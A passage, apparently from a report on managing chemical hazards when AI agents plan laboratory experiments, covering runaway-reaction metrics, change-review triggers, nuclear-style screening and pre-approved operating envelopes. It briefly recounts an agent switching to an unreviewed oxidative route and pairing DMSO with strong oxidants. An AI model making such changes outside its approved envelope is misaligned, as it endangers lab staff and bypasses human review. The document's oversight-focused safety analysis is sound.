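The full temperature rise is possible only if none of the reagent has reacted when the cooling fails. Chemists often add a reagent gradually to avoid this. The reagent that has entered the vessel but not yet reacted is called the accumulation.

The maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction (MTSR) is the process temperature plus the adiabatic rise multiplied by the fraction of reagent that has accumulated unreacted. It assumes that someone stops the feed when the cooling fails. Suppose the 100 kJ reaction runs at 30 °C and 2 moles per litre. If at most 20% of the reagent accumulates, the MTSR is about 53 °C. If a slower substitute lets 90% accumulate, the MTSR is about 133 °C, although the total heat is the same.

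If the 250 kJ reagent accumulated to 20%, the mixture would reach only 87 °C. The slow reagent could make it much hotter, although a reviewer who compared heats of reaction would pick the 250 kJ reagent as the most dangerous of the three.

Some reactions also start late, as Merck's Blaise reaction did, and reagent builds up in the meantime. The University of Illinois advises going back to a small scale whenever a reagent changes.

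Running colder isn't always safer. ESCIS describes an industrial sulfonation in which the intended reaction could raise the temperature by about 125 °C. At 90 °C the reaction was so slow that reagent accumulated, and if cooling had failed, its reaction would have heated the mixture enough to trigger a violent decomposition. At 190 °C little reagent accumulated, but the decomposition was already fast. The best of the three temperatures tested was 140 °C. A substitute reagent would have its own safe range, and the old set point might be above or below it.

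### When the mixture starts to decompose

The hazard also depends on whether anything in the mixture decomposes at the temperatures it could reach. Laboratories often report an onset temperature, at which an instrument first detects heat from decomposition. This temperature is useful for comparing samples, but it is not a safe limit, because decomposition also occurs below it, too slowly for the instrument to detect. A more sensitive instrument gives a lower onset temperature.

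A better measure is the time to maximum rate, which is how long a perfectly insulated mixture would take to reach the peak of its runaway. ESCIS estimates it as:

time to maximum rate = (specific heat × R × T²) ÷ (initial heat output × activation energy)

R is the gas constant, T is the starting temperature in kelvin, the heat output is in watts per kilogram, and the activation energy describes how strongly the reaction speeds up with temperature. In ESCIS's worked example, for a material that gives off 1 watt per kilogram at 100 °C, the time is 6.4 hours when it starts at 100 °C, 56 hours at 75 °C and 490 hours at 53 °C.

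Stoessel rates the probability of runaway as low when the time is 24 hours or more, because people can notice and respond before it happens, and as high when the time is 8 hours or less. The temperature at which the time is 24 hours is called TD24. For ESCIS's material it would be about 85 °C.

Cooling has to return well before the time runs out. Slides from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' course *Technical Process Safety Seminar* describe a "time of no return", after which even fully restored cooling can't stop the runaway.

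Reagents that do the same job can differ a lot in stability. *Advances and mechanistic insight on the catalytic Mitsunobu reaction using recyclable azo reagents* compares reagents for the Mitsunobu reaction, which joins an alcohol to an acid. When heated, three established reagents give off a large burst of heat between 210 and 250 °C. Two newer ones gave no such burst and seemed to boil instead. That is encouraging, but a sample that can boil away during a test may be gone before it gets hot enough to decompose.

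### Stoessel's criticality classes

Stoessel combines these measures into five criticality classes by comparing four temperatures: the process temperature, the MTSR, TD24 and the highest temperature the equipment allows, which in an open vessel is the boiling point.

In classes 1 and 2, the intended reaction could not heat the mixture to its boiling point or to TD24, and the process needs no special measures. If something else heated a class 1 mixture, it would boil before it reached TD24, which provides a second barrier that class 2 lacks. A class 3 mixture can boil but can't reach TD24. A class 4 mixture could reach TD24 if boiling didn't limit its temperature. A class 5 mixture passes TD24 before it boils, so boiling can't keep it below TD24, and Stoessel calls for a redesigned process or emergency measures.

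The table applies the classes to the 100 kJ reaction and three invented substitutes, each changing one property. All four run at 30 °C and 2 moles per litre in a solvent that boils at 80 °C.

| Reagent | Heat per mole | Accumulation | MTSR | TD24 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 kJ | 20% | 53 °C | 120 °C | 1 |
| More energetic | 250 kJ | 20% | 87 °C | 120 °C | 3 |
| Slower | 100 kJ | 90% | 133 °C | 120 °C | 4 |
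| Less stable mixture | 100 kJ | 20% | 53 °C | 45 °C | 5 |

The last row is the most worrying. The intended reaction releases the same heat at the same rate as before, so someone watching a normal run would see no difference.

The class describes the whole process, so a laboratory can sometimes lower it by changing how it uses the reagent while keeping the same reagent. If slower addition cut the accumulation in the last row to 5%, the MTSR would fall to about 36 °C and the process would move from class 5 to class 2. Stoessel gives feed control as a way to make the same move. The process would stay in class 2 only while the feed control worked, and a pump that delivered everything at once would return it to class 5.

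Relying on boiling, as in classes 3 and 4, also carries risks. One of Stoessel's examples is a 2,500 kg batch in acetone at 40 °C, with an MTSR of 81 °C. Acetone boils at 56 °C, so a cooling failure would turn about 200 kg of it into vapour. If that vapour escaped, it could make nearly 6,000 cubic metres of air flammable. The condenser can remove 250 kilowatts and the boiling batch produces about 200, so the condenser is adequate as long as its own cooling still works. With a reagent that reacted 30% faster at the boiling point, the batch would produce more heat than the condenser could remove.

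### The same swap in a larger vessel

The criticality class assumes that no heat escapes, so it doesn't depend on the size of the vessel. In practice, a larger vessel comes closer to that assumption because it has less wall area per unit of volume. For a spherical vessel, this ratio is six divided by the diameter.

Suppose the coolant is 10 °C colder than the mixture and each square metre of wall transfers 200 watts per degree of difference. A spherical vessel 10 centimetres across, which holds about half a litre, can then lose 120 watts per litre. One that is a metre across, and holds about 520 litres, can lose only 12 watts per litre.

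If the 100 kJ reaction at 2 moles per litre releases its heat evenly over an hour, it produces 56 watts per litre, which the small vessel can easily remove. The 250 kJ substitute produces 139 watts per litre, slightly more than the small vessel can remove. In the large vessel, the original reaction would need at least 4.6 hours and the substitute at least 11.6. A substitution that slightly exceeds a flask's cooling capacity could therefore far exceed a production vessel's on the same schedule.

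Stored material is more sensitive to size because it isn't stirred. ESCIS calculated how spheres of different sizes would behave if made of a solid that gives off 0.1 watts per kilogram at 75 °C. A half-kilogram sphere warms by half a degree and stays there, a 50-kilogram sphere warms by 13 degrees, and a five-tonne sphere runs away after 64 hours. Small size protects much less when the material heats quickly. If the same solid starts at 129 °C, even the half-kilogram sphere runs away within an hour.

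The classes will usually overstate the danger in a microlitre well, where they are more useful as a warning about a later move to a flask.

### Looking up, estimating and measuring

A reviewer can look up densities, boiling points and, for common liquids, specific heats. Heats of reaction are harder to find for new compounds, but a reviewer can estimate them. *A Simple Method of Estimating Exothermicity by Average Bond Energy Summation* (Craven, 1987) compares the energy needed to split the starting materials into separate atoms with the energy needed to split the assumed products. Modern programs instead add up values for small pieces of each molecule.

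Kapuscinski (2023), in *Comparing Heat of Reaction data produced from TAFFI Component Increment Theory (TCIT)*, tested two such programs against measured values. Of 16 predictions for decomposition reactions, 10 were within 20% and the worst was off by 42%. The programs did less well on the three reactions involving sulfur. One program could not handle one of them, and for another it predicted that the reaction would absorb 97 kJ per mole, cooling the mixture, when it actually released 88 kJ per mole.

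The programs also need the reaction products as an input. For one compound in Kapuscinski's comparison, the same program gave 192 kJ per mole with one set of assumed products and 246 with another, while the measured value was 209. This is a particular problem for decomposition, because people often don't know what will form.

A 20% error in the heat is often tolerable. In the first row of the table above, it would move the MTSR by less than 5 degrees. Errors in the decomposition data matter much more because the time to maximum rate depends exponentially on temperature. ESCIS warns that measurement errors, variations in quality and traces of a catalyst can change this time as much as a temperature change of several tens of degrees would.

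Measuring accumulation and decomposition usually requires calorimetry. Small-sample tests like those Merck requires work as a quick screen. A reaction calorimeter runs the intended process in a stirred vessel of a litre or two and measures both the heat released and the accumulation. HSE's *Chemical reactor safety* describes adiabatic calorimeters, which keep heat losses very low to study the runaway itself. Gibson's conference paper, *A Strategy for Process Safety in the Fine Chemical and Speciality Chemical Industries*, says that no single technique gives a comprehensive assessment.

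Measurements have their own errors. *Photochemically Mediated Ring Expansion of Indoles and Pyrroles with Chlorodiazirines* reports tests of seven closely related reagents in sealed, high-pressure containers. Onset temperatures ranged from 77 to 92 °C, and decomposition energies varied by nearly 50 kJ per mole. An earlier measurement in a vented pan gave about the same onset temperature but about 30 kJ per mole less energy.

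Even the same chemical can behave differently when it comes from another supplier. Wei and Morton (2022) tested supposedly identical monomers from three vendors and found different onset temperatures. An agent that reorders a reagent from a cheaper supplier might not count the change as a substitution.

A laboratory should test the mixture as well as the new reagent alone, because a good result for the reagent is weak evidence that the mixture is stable. ESCIS notes that nitroaromatic compounds decompose appreciably faster in sulfuric acid than when pure.

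### What a heat balance misses

A reaction can release little heat and still burst a vessel. A reaction that gives off one mole of gas per mole of reagent produces about 49 litres of gas at room temperature from each litre of a mixture containing 2 moles of reagent per litre. In a sealed, half-full vial, the pressure would rise by roughly 49 atmospheres if none of the gas dissolved. A substitute that adds a gaseous by-product can therefore make a closed container unsafe without changing any of the temperatures in the table.

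Toxicity doesn't appear in the calculation either, and whatever forms in a decomposition may be poisonous even if the reagent isn't.

Some solids can decompose without getting hot throughout. In a deflagration, a reaction starts at one hot spot and spreads through the rest of the material, and it may not need air. A detonation can start from friction or a blow. Heat-balance figures describe a mixture at a uniform temperature, so they can leave out both hazards.

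It is difficult to predict which solids will do this. *Scalable Synthesis of a Masked Thiophenol* reports tests on two salts that differ only in their counter-ion, the ion that balances the main molecule's charge. One raised no concern, while the other passed a widely used screening rule for shock sensitivity but failed a stricter rule from Pfizer. The researchers treated the second salt as a hazard to avoid, which seems sensible when screens disagree.

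A new reagent may also leave a less stable product or residue for later steps. *Criticality Classes for Physical Unit Operations* (Stoessel, Nanchen and Tran-Van, 2025) extends the classes to drying and storage, where the main danger is a heating system that gets too hot. In one example, a product that dries at 50 °C is stable up to 110 °C, but the dryer's steam could heat it to 160 °C. That puts the operation in class 5, and replacing the steam with hot water brings it down to class 2. If a different reagent left an impurity that lowered the product's stability limit, hot water might no longer be safe.

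The safe temperature also depends on how long the material is held. TD24 suits short operations, but for drums stored for two months, Stoessel and colleagues use the temperature at which the time to maximum rate is 240 days, four times the storage period. A waste container that stands for weeks needs a similarly strict limit, and it may also hold residues that react with the new reagent.

Finally, the material the equipment is made of may affect the hazard. Gibson describes a plant that replaced a stainless steel part with a mild steel one, which catalysed a rapid decomposition. Another plant switched to a plastic-lined reactor, and static electricity ignited the vapour inside. Changing a reagent can also lead to catalysed decomposition, because metal that was harmless to the old reagent may catalyse the decomposition of the new one.

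## Which changes by an agent should trigger a fresh hazard review?

Most of the changes an agent proposes will be harmless, but a laboratory needs a way to identify the harmful ones before anyone has studied them. The US process safety rule exempts only replacements in kind, meaning new items that satisfy the design specification. Engineers usually apply this test to parts such as valves, but it can also work for chemicals if the specification is good enough.

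### The same substance from another supplier

Sandia National Laboratories (2011) asked trainees in its *Management of Change* slides whether ordering the same ingredient from a different supplier is a change or a replacement in kind. The slides don't give an answer, but it depends on what the specification covers.

Suppose a procedure uses the solvent tetrahydrofuran (THF) with lithium aluminium hydride, which reacts with water to release hydrogen. A dry grade of THF might contain 0.005% water by weight and a wetter grade 0.5%. A litre of the wetter grade holds about 4.4 grams of water, enough to release at least 6 litres of hydrogen, about a hundred times as much as the dry grade would. Both grades meet a specification that lists only "THF", but if the specification limits water to 0.01%, the wetter grade fails it, and using that grade is a change that needs a review.

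A useful reagent specification would therefore state the name, purity, physical form, concentration of any solution, and type and amount of stabiliser. It would also limit water and any impurity that affects the hazard. All three monomers that Wei and Morton tested might have met a specification that gave only a name and a purity.

Sandia quotes a stricter definition of replacement in kind from the Center for Chemical Process Safety. An alternative qualifies if the specification explicitly provides for it and it does not adversely affect the function or safety of the item or anything associated with it. This deals with loose specifications, but it is somewhat circular, because someone has to know a replacement is safe before exempting it from a safety review.

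One option is to make the difficult judgments when writing the specification. AIChE noted in 2022 that deciding whether something is a replacement in kind may need a specialist, even for a valve or a transmitter. For a reagent, a chemist could set the limits once, and software could then compare each supplier's certificate of analysis with them.

### A different substance that does the same job

Having the same synthetic function does not make one substance a replacement in kind for another. A pump's specification can be mostly functional because flow, pressure and materials cover most of what matters, but a reagent's function covers only the reaction the chemist wants. For example, sodium borohydride and lithium aluminium hydride are both reducing agents, which add electrons or hydrogen to another molecule. Chemists often use sodium borohydride in alcohol, but lithium aluminium hydride reacts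 violently with alcohol.

A specification can still name alternatives. If a chemist has reviewed both TEMPO and 4-hydroxy-TEMPO for a procedure and the specification allows either, an agent can switch between them without a new review.

Chemists often buy a compound as a salt, and it is safer to treat a new salt form as a new reagent, even if the change looks small. Changing the counter-ion leaves the useful part of the molecule alone, but it can affect shock sensitivity, and some counter-ions, such as perchlorate, are oxidants themselves. The new salt may also have a different molar mass, so an agent that kept the same mass would change the number of moles.

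Solvents from the same family share some hazards. Diethyl ether and THF can both form explosive peroxides in storage, so part of the old review would still apply after a switch. But diethyl ether boils at 35 °C and THF at 66 °C. If the cooling fails and only boiling limits the temperature, the mixture can get 31 degrees hotter in THF. By the rule of thumb that reaction rates double with every 10 °C, it would react eight or nine times as fast.

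A new catalyst needs the same review as a new reagent, however little of it the agent adds. A catalyst may make up only 1% of a mixture, so a trigger based on quantity would miss it. In one of Sandia's exercises, a plant chemist thinks a new catalyst will raise the yield by 5%, and trainees have to work out what might go wrong. The catalyst might double the speed of the reaction, which would release the same total heat in half the time. It might also speed up a decomposition.

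The hardest case is a new combination of reagents that reviewers have already approved separately. A list of 40 approved chemicals contains 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Approving each chemical gives little assurance that these combinations are safe, as the DMSO and strong oxidants in Molecule.one's plan showed. Even approving pairs may not be enough. After the chemist's test at CONDEA Vista, a table of pairs would have listed aluminium and water as compatible, but the aluminium chloride in the sludge made them dangerous together.

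### How nuclear operators screen changes

US nuclear operators have a more developed way of sorting changes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a reactor based on a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, its procedures and the accidents it must withstand. Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, determines which changes an operator may make without first asking the NRC to amend the licence.

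Operators usually begin with a quick screening, asking whether the change could adversely affect something the plant relies on for safety, how people control that thing, or the analysis showing that it will work. In its inspection manual *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021), the NRC tells inspectors that the size of an adverse effect is irrelevant at this stage. A change goes to a full evaluation if it has any adverse effect or the operator can't rule one out.

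The operator needs a licence amendment if a change meets any one of the evaluation's eight criteria. Four cover changes that more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of accidents or malfunctions already covered in the report. Two cover changes that could cause a different type of accident or a malfunction with a different result. The last two cover the design limits of the barriers that contain radioactive material, and changes to the method of analysis.

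Washington State's refinery rule, in force since December 2024, makes a similar distinction. It requires employers to consider both whether a change creates a new hazard and whether it worsens an existing one. Comparing temperatures and quantities may show that a known hazard has worsened, but it won't reveal a new one.

The nuclear rule is especially useful for experiments because it covers any test that takes equipment outside the analysed limits and any test that is "inconsistent with the analyses or descriptions" in the safety report. The agent that switched from amide formation to an oxidative route stayed within every numerical limit, but its experiment was inconsistent with an analysis of amide formation, so a rule like 50.59 would have required an evaluation.

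Several parts of the nuclear practice would also suit a laboratory. NRC inspectors expect operators to look for indirect effects, where a change to one component affects another. A word search of the safety report might miss these, according to the inspection manual. Operators also can't offset a problem with an improvement elsewhere. By the same rule, a reagent that releases less heat would still need a review if its mixture decomposed at a lower temperature. And when an operator makes a change under 50.59 without a license amendment, it must keep a written evaluation of why it didn't need one. OSHA requires no such record when an employer decides that a change is a replacement in kind.

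The comparison is limited because a reactor has a long, detailed safety report, while a laboratory's baseline may be a two-page form. If the form doesn't list the accidents the reviewers considered, nobody can tell whether a new accident is of a different type. A laboratory that wants to use this test has to write down its accident scenarios first.

The NRC is also reconsidering section 50.59. *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that a proposal unveiled on 1 July would let operators use quantitative risk results to show that an increase is minimal. It would also let operators with an approved programme for checking their models change some methods of analysis without NRC review. The NRC had not finalised these amendments by 28 October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the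 first major change to reactor regulations under the same executive order. Laboratories would struggle to make a similar quantitative case, because nobody counts their accidents well enough to estimate how often a type of change causes one.

### Triggers and outcomes

A laboratory can sort an agent's changes into four outcomes:

- **Proceed and log:** the change runs, and software records it.
- **Automatic check:** software compares the proposal with rules and data that people have approved, and sends it to an expert if it fails or if data are missing.
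- **Expert review:** a chemist who did not propose the change examines it, which may take five minutes or several hours.
- **Full team study:** a group carries out a what-if study or a HAZOP. For a simple laboratory set-up, two or three people may be enough.

The sources in the last column of the table below support treating each item as a trigger, but none of them sets out the whole scheme, and the choice of outcome for each item is a judgement. The table assumes work in flasks or larger vessels.

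| Change | Why it matters | Outcome | Basis for the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same substance from another supplier, meeting a full specification | The hazard should stay the same | Proceed and log | OSHA; Sandia |
| New reagent, solvent or catalyst | Heat, speed, gas or stability may change | Expert review | OSHA; Mattox and colleagues |
| New reaction class | The old review covers different chemistry | Full team study | OSHA; National Academies |
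| New combination of approved substances | Substances that are safe separately may react together | Automatic check | OSHA; Mocellin and colleagues |
| Larger quantity or higher concentration, within reviewed limits | The mixture can release more heat and gas | Automatic check | Stony Brook University; CSB on Synthron |
| Different order or rate of addition | Unreacted reagent may build up | Expert review | Mocellin and colleagues; CSB on Morton |
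| Any value outside the reviewed limits | Nobody has assessed those conditions | Expert review | OSHA; CSB |
| Different vessel, closure, material or sensor | Cooling, venting or side reactions may change | Expert review | OSHA; Gibson |
| Different quench, work-up or cleaning method | Leftover material may react violently | Expert review | CSB |
| Different residues entering shared waste | The container mixes many experiments | Automatic check | Mattox and colleagues |
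| Unexpected heat, gas, pressure or solid | The earlier review may have been wrong | Stop, then expert review | Mattox and colleagues; CSB |
| Many small changes since the last study | Each may pass while the total is unsafe | Full team study | OSHA |

If a change fits several rows, the strictest outcome applies. The agent's switch to 4-hydroxy-TEMPO would have needed an expert review, though probably a short one. A strong oxidant in DMSO would also have needed one, because the oxidant was a new reagent, and the check on combinations should have flagged the solvent too.

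The software should identify a change from the laboratory's records, such as the barcode on a bottle, rather than from the agent's description, because "another oxidant" could describe either swap. *Examples of Changes that Should Be Considered for Inclusion in the Scope*, a training handout that OSHA funded but does not necessarily endorse, recommends that every MOC system include a category for anything that "feels" like a change but fits nowhere else. Similarly, the software could send a person any part of a plan that its rules don't cover.

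A percentage change in quantity is a poor trigger on its own, as Synthron's slightly larger order showed. The automatic check should instead recalculate the heat, gas and cooling for the new recipe and compare the results with fixed limits. It needs to do this even for small increases, which is easy for software.

Laboratories should track how small changes add up since the last full study. A laboratory might hold a new study after 20 logged changes to a procedure, or sooner if any quantity has moved by 25% from its value at the last study. These numbers are only examples. An agent could make 20 changes in a day, so it makes more sense to schedule studies by the number of changes than by years.

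Returning to an old reagent can also be a change. Sandia tells plants to restore exactly the previous conditions after a temporary change or carry out another MOC. If residues of the substitute remain in a tube or waste bottle, the laboratory hasn't restored the previous conditions.

Unexpected results are harder to define, because experiments are meant to produce them. A rule that stopped work after every poor yield would have constantly halted Molecule.one's sulfonamide project. A poor yield in a small well can usually just be logged. Work should stop after any unexplained heat, gas or pressure. It should also stop if the yield is poor before scaling up to a larger batch, because unreacted material may still be in the vessel.

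A fault at night may also leave no time for a normal review. For emergency changes in plants, Sandia advises getting at least verbal approval from management and completing the usual MOC process as soon as possible. An agent could have a shutdown sequence that people have reviewed in advance, such as stopping the feeds and keeping the cooling on. Before doing anything else, such as adding water to a hot mixture, it would have to call someone for approval.

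### Too many reviews or too few

The right threshold for a review depends on what an accident would cost. Suppose a review takes a chemist half an hour, costs $50 and catches half of the hazards. If an accident with a flask costs $50,000 on average, the review pays for itself when at least one change in 500 would otherwise cause an accident. In a microlitre well, where an accident might do $500 of damage, it pays for itself only when at least one change in five would. These figures are invented, and money is a poor measure of an injury, but they show why the same threshold can't suit every scale.

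One in 500 is a high accident rate. The eight chemists in the earlier example would make about 4,000 changes a year, so at that rate they would have eight such accidents annually, which few research groups would tolerate. Most changes by trained chemists must therefore be safer than this, and a half-hour review of each change would be excessive. If an expert can dismiss a simple case in five minutes, the break-even point falls to one in 3,000. This is a good reason to keep expert reviews short unless the reviewing chemist finds something to worry about.

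The accident rate for chemists may not apply to agents, though. A chemist who changes a reagent usually thinks about the hazard, at least briefly, even if no rule requires it. An agent may do so too, but a laboratory shouldn't assume it does without testing. When an agent bases experiments in 96 wells on the same faulty idea, they are not 96 independent chances to notice the mistake.

For microlitre wells, it seems reasonable to relax most outcomes by one level. A new reagent would then need an automatic check, and a new reaction class would need an expert review. Highly toxic substances, potentially explosive solids and shared waste should keep the stricter outcomes, since a small well gives little protection against these hazards.

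When there are too many reviews, researchers soon complain about delays, but a hazardous change that escapes review may cause no trouble for months, as happened at Morton and T2. A laboratory that responds only to complaints will therefore relax its triggers over time. It could counter this by having an expert examine a random sample, say one in 50, of the changes that software allowed to proceed without review. If the expert finds some that should have been reviewed, the triggers are too loose.

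Triggering too many reviews can also reduce safety, because a chemist who has approved 99 harmless changes may not read the hundredth carefully. Oregon OSHA's wording, "any change whatsoever", suits a plant where changes are rare, but it would require too many reviews in a laboratory that changes something in every experiment. AIChE advises that sites with many changes may need a more specific procedure and more staff to carry it out. It also says that sites with a strong safety culture can rely more on the judgement of trained employees, while others need more prescriptive rules. An agent's high rate of changes and uncertain judgement are both reasons to use specific, written triggers.

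### When the laboratory changes the agent

The laboratory may also change the agent itself, for example by installing a new version of the model, rewording the prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), or adding a tool, such as one for ordering chemicals. Any of these changes may alter what the agent does next, even though none directly alters a chemical.

Process safety practice suggests that these count as changes. OSHA's guidance lists "computer program revisions" alongside changes to alarms and interlocks (devices that block unsafe actions). The OSHA-funded training handout includes both computerised controls and the rotation of plant managers. For research reactors, the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Safety in the Utilization and Modification of Research Reactors* counts changes to experiments, to software important to safety and to the organisation as modifications.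 It therefore makes little difference whether a laboratory thinks of its agent as control software or as a kind of colleague.

Organisational changes are easy to overlook. The Fisher Phillips law-firm article *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery* guesses that fewer than one in ten safety and HR professionals have read Fairfax's 2009 memorandum on them. Washington L&I, the state's labour department, included organisational changes in a draft definition of "change" for its refinery rule, provided they could affect a process. A laboratory that drops the step in which a chemist reads the agent's plan has made an organisational change, even if the software is the same.

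A new model version would be hard to justify as a replacement in kind. It may score higher on every chemistry test and still propose different experiments, and a laboratory is unlikely to have a specification for its agent's judgement. Where no specification exists, Sandia advises reviewers to consider what the existing item has to do. For an agent, this might include declining to use a reagent whose stability is unknown, or reporting a pressure rise instead of repeating the experiment.

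The nuclear industry has dealt with some of these problems in digital controls. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, lists three concerns when a plant installs digital equipment (NEI, 2020). The equipment may fail in different ways from what it replaces, it may combine functions that used to be separate, and a single software fault may affect several systems at once. All three apply to agents. A laboratory that runs ten workstations with one model could see the same mistake at all ten, whereas ten chemists would probably make different mistakes.

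How much review an update needs depends on whether the laboratory relies on the agent's judgement for safety. If separate software blocks every chemical, quantity and condition that people haven't reviewed, a new model version may need only an automatic check, such as running the old and new versions on the same past problems and comparing their proposals. But if the only protection against mixing DMSO with strong oxidants is a sentence in the prompt, editing the prompt is like altering an interlock and needs an expert review.

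A new tool deserves more caution, because it can introduce hazards that nobody considered when setting the agent's limits. An automatic check is probably enough for a tool that searches the literature, but a tool that opens a gas valve or orders new chemicals needs at least an expert review, and a team study if the agent could use it without approval.

Testing a new version of an agent on past problems provides limited reassurance. If the new version makes no dangerous proposals in 200 test cases, its true rate of dangerous proposals could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. In a plan for 384 separate experiments, a 1.5% rate would mean about six dangerous ones. This upper limit applies only if the test cases resemble the agent's future work, which is doubtful if the new version tends to explore different chemistry.

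An outside company that hosts the model may be able to replace or adjust it under the same name, without anyone at the laboratory proposing the change. NRC requires operators to review unintended changes that they don't reverse. A laboratory could follow the same principle by fixing the model version in its contract or settings, recording the version with each experiment, and pausing new chemistry if the version changes.

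The software that checks hazards needs the strictest control. Under section 50.59, an operator can freely replace the method behind its safety analysis only if the new method gives results that are conservative or essentially the same, or if the NRC has approved it for that use. A laboratory that updates its program for estimating heats of reaction should likewise rerun old cases and have an expert examine any that now look safer. If one model both proposes and checks experiments, an update changes both steps, and a hazard that the new version misses in planning may get past the check for the same reason.

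## Can a range of changes be approved in advance?

A laboratory can avoid most individual reviews by approving a range of chemicals, quantities and conditions in a single review. The agent can make changes within this range, called the approved envelope, without further permission. Any change outside it goes back to a reviewer.

The Molecular Foundry's form approves a small range of conditions in advance for a human researcher, with limits on temperature, time and grams of sodium borohydride. Limits for an agent need more thorough testing, because a researcher might run a few experiments near the middle of each range, while an agent can run hundreds and may try extreme combinations that the reviewer never considered.

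### The design space in drug manufacturing

Drug companies in Europe have been able to get a "design space" approved in advance since 2006. *ICH guideline Q8 (R2) on pharmaceutical development* (2017), the European Medicines Agency's edition of an international guideline, defines this as the combinations of material properties and process settings that a company has shown to give a product of assured quality. The company proposes the design space and a regulator assesses it. After approval, "working within the design space is not considered as a change". Moving outside it is a change and normally needs the regulator's approval.

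A design space covers more than the US exemption for replacements in kind, because it lets a company deliberately adjust its process. But it concerns the quality of the medicine. Settings that make good tablets could still be dangerous for the operator, so a company would have to assess hazards separately across the same range of settings.

To support a design space, the company first uses earlier knowledge and early results to rank the variables that might affect the product. It then studies the important ones through planned experiments, models of the mechanism or both. Its application must explain which variables it considered and identify any that it never varied. EMA looks at the knowledge gained rather than the amount of data. For example, a thousand good runs at 40 °C reveal little about how the process behaves at 20 °C. ICH's *Q8, Q9 and Q10 Questions & Answers (R5)* (2024) warns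 that records from a process with narrow operating ranges may not be enough to support a wider region.

A company can do this work at small scale, but it must justify applying the results to production. EMA recommends using quantities that don't depend on scale, such as the shear rate in a liquid instead of the stirrer's speed. For heat, a laboratory could limit the watts per litre that the cooling has to remove.

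The guideline doesn't require a company to find the point at which its process fails. That is reasonable for tablets, since a company can also test a batch and discard it if it fails. For a runaway reaction, a laboratory needs some idea of where the danger begins. It has to estimate this from calorimetry on small samples and leave a safety margin, because it can't run a full flask under harsher and harsher conditions until something goes wrong.

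The precedent is weakest for reagents. ICH says a design space for a medicine's formulation can cover "not component but rather composition", meaning the amounts and physical properties of the ingredients but not their identities. The precedent therefore supports letting an agent vary temperatures and quantities within a range much more strongly than letting it choose chemicals freely.

### Safe ranges with an unsafe corner

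The simplest way to set limits is to vary one setting at a time and note where the results stay acceptable. EMA calls the resulting limits a proven acceptable range, and says that a combination of such ranges does not make a design space, since the settings may interact.

The earlier reaction, which releases 100 kilojoules per mole in a solvent that boils at 80 °C, runs more slowly when cold, so more unreacted reagent accumulates. Suppose that 60% of the reagent accumulates at 20 °C, 20% at 40 °C and 10% at 60 °C. The table shows how hot the intended reaction could make the mixture if the cooling failed, ignoring boiling.

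| Process temperature | 0.5 moles per litre | 1 mole per litre | 2 moles per litre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 37 °C | 54 °C | 89 °C |
| 40 °C | 46 °C | 51 °C | 63 °C |
| 60 °C | 63 °C | 66 °C | 71 °C |

A chemist might test all three temperatures at 0.5 moles per litre and then all three concentrations at 40 °C. None of these five mixtures could exceed 63 °C, so the chemist might approve 20–60 °C and 0.5–2 moles per litre. But those ranges include an untested mixture, at 20 °C and 2 moles per litre, that could boil.

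The chemist could cap the concentration at 1 mole per litre, which is easy to remember but rules out two acceptable conditions, or let the limit vary with temperature. EMA illustrates the same choice with two settings for making tablets. When the first setting is 46, a curved boundary allows the second to reach 1.5, while a simpler rectangular boundary limits it to 1.1. Software can apply either boundary equally easily, so a laboratory with an agent has less reason to accept the smaller region, provided a chemist can still check the formula.

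Nobody can test every combination of settings, since even ten settings at three levels each give 59,049. ICH does not expect companies to study all the interactions, but they must justify which ones they study. For a hazardous reaction, someone who understands the chemistry needs to make that choice.

### Writing the boundary for software

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, gives the envelope a mathematical form. It borrows the term "operational design domain" from automated driving, where it means the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive itself. For a laboratory, x stands for the current state of everything relevant, such as temperatures, pressures, stocks of materials and progress through the procedure. The approved region is:

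C = {x : c_i(x) ≤ 0 for every i}

Each c_i is a rule that turns the state into a number, and the state passes if the number is zero or less. For a maximum of 60 °C, the rule is the temperature minus 60. A mixture at 55 °C scores −5 and passes, while one at 65 °C scores 5 and fails. The state must pass every rule, so a wide margin on pressure can't make up for a temperature that is too high.

Chemical compatibility is also one of the constraints in *Safe-SDL*, which calls it a "Knowledge Boundary" to distinguish it from equipment limits. This constraint fits the same formula but is much harder to write, because subtraction can't determine whether DMSO is safe with a particular oxidant. A programmer could assign −1 to approved mixtures and 1 to all others, but someone would still have to work out which mixtures to approve.

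Temperatures can also be ranked. If a mixture takes more than a day to run away from 100 °C, it will normally take longer from 60 °C. Reagents such as TEMPO and strong oxidants can't be ranked on a comparable scale, so testing one may not help much in predicting how another will behave. A laboratory could instead set limits on measured properties, such as allowing any solvent that boils above 100 °C. DMSO would pass because it boils at 189 °C, but it could still react with the oxidant.

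For chemicals, the safest envelope is probably a closed list of complete mixtures, each with its own numerical limits. The software would treat every mixture not on the list as outside the envelope, including those nobody has thought of. This gives the agent less freedom, but a chemist can actually review the list.

Another approach is to limit the agent's actions. In *PUDA* (2026), a software system for laboratory equipment, the agent chooses named commands and their settings, while human-reviewed code operates the hardware. The agent can't rewrite that code during an experiment, so it couldn't remove a temperature cut-off written into the code. But a command to dispense a millilitre could be safe with one bottle and dangerous with another. *PUDA* leaves limits on such commands to the device software, interlocks, laboratory procedures or human review.

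A command can also be safe at one moment and unsafe at another. Adding 5 millilitres to a vial is fine if the vial is empty but not if it is full. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that first runs each block of commands on a virtual copy of the equipment in its current state. In one test, the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips, spanning at least 72.0 millimetres, into a trough 71.2 millimetres long. The simulator rejected the move, and the agent used seven tips instead.

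But the virtual copy may not match the real equipment. In another test, each step should have halved the concentration of a dye. For three of the four dyes, the concentration fell by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5, because dense dye stayed at the bottom of the wells. After five such steps, the real concentration would be four to six times the planned one, and a check based on the plan could pass a mixture well over the limit. Delley and colleagues used only dyes and water, so their tests provide little evidence about chemical hazards.

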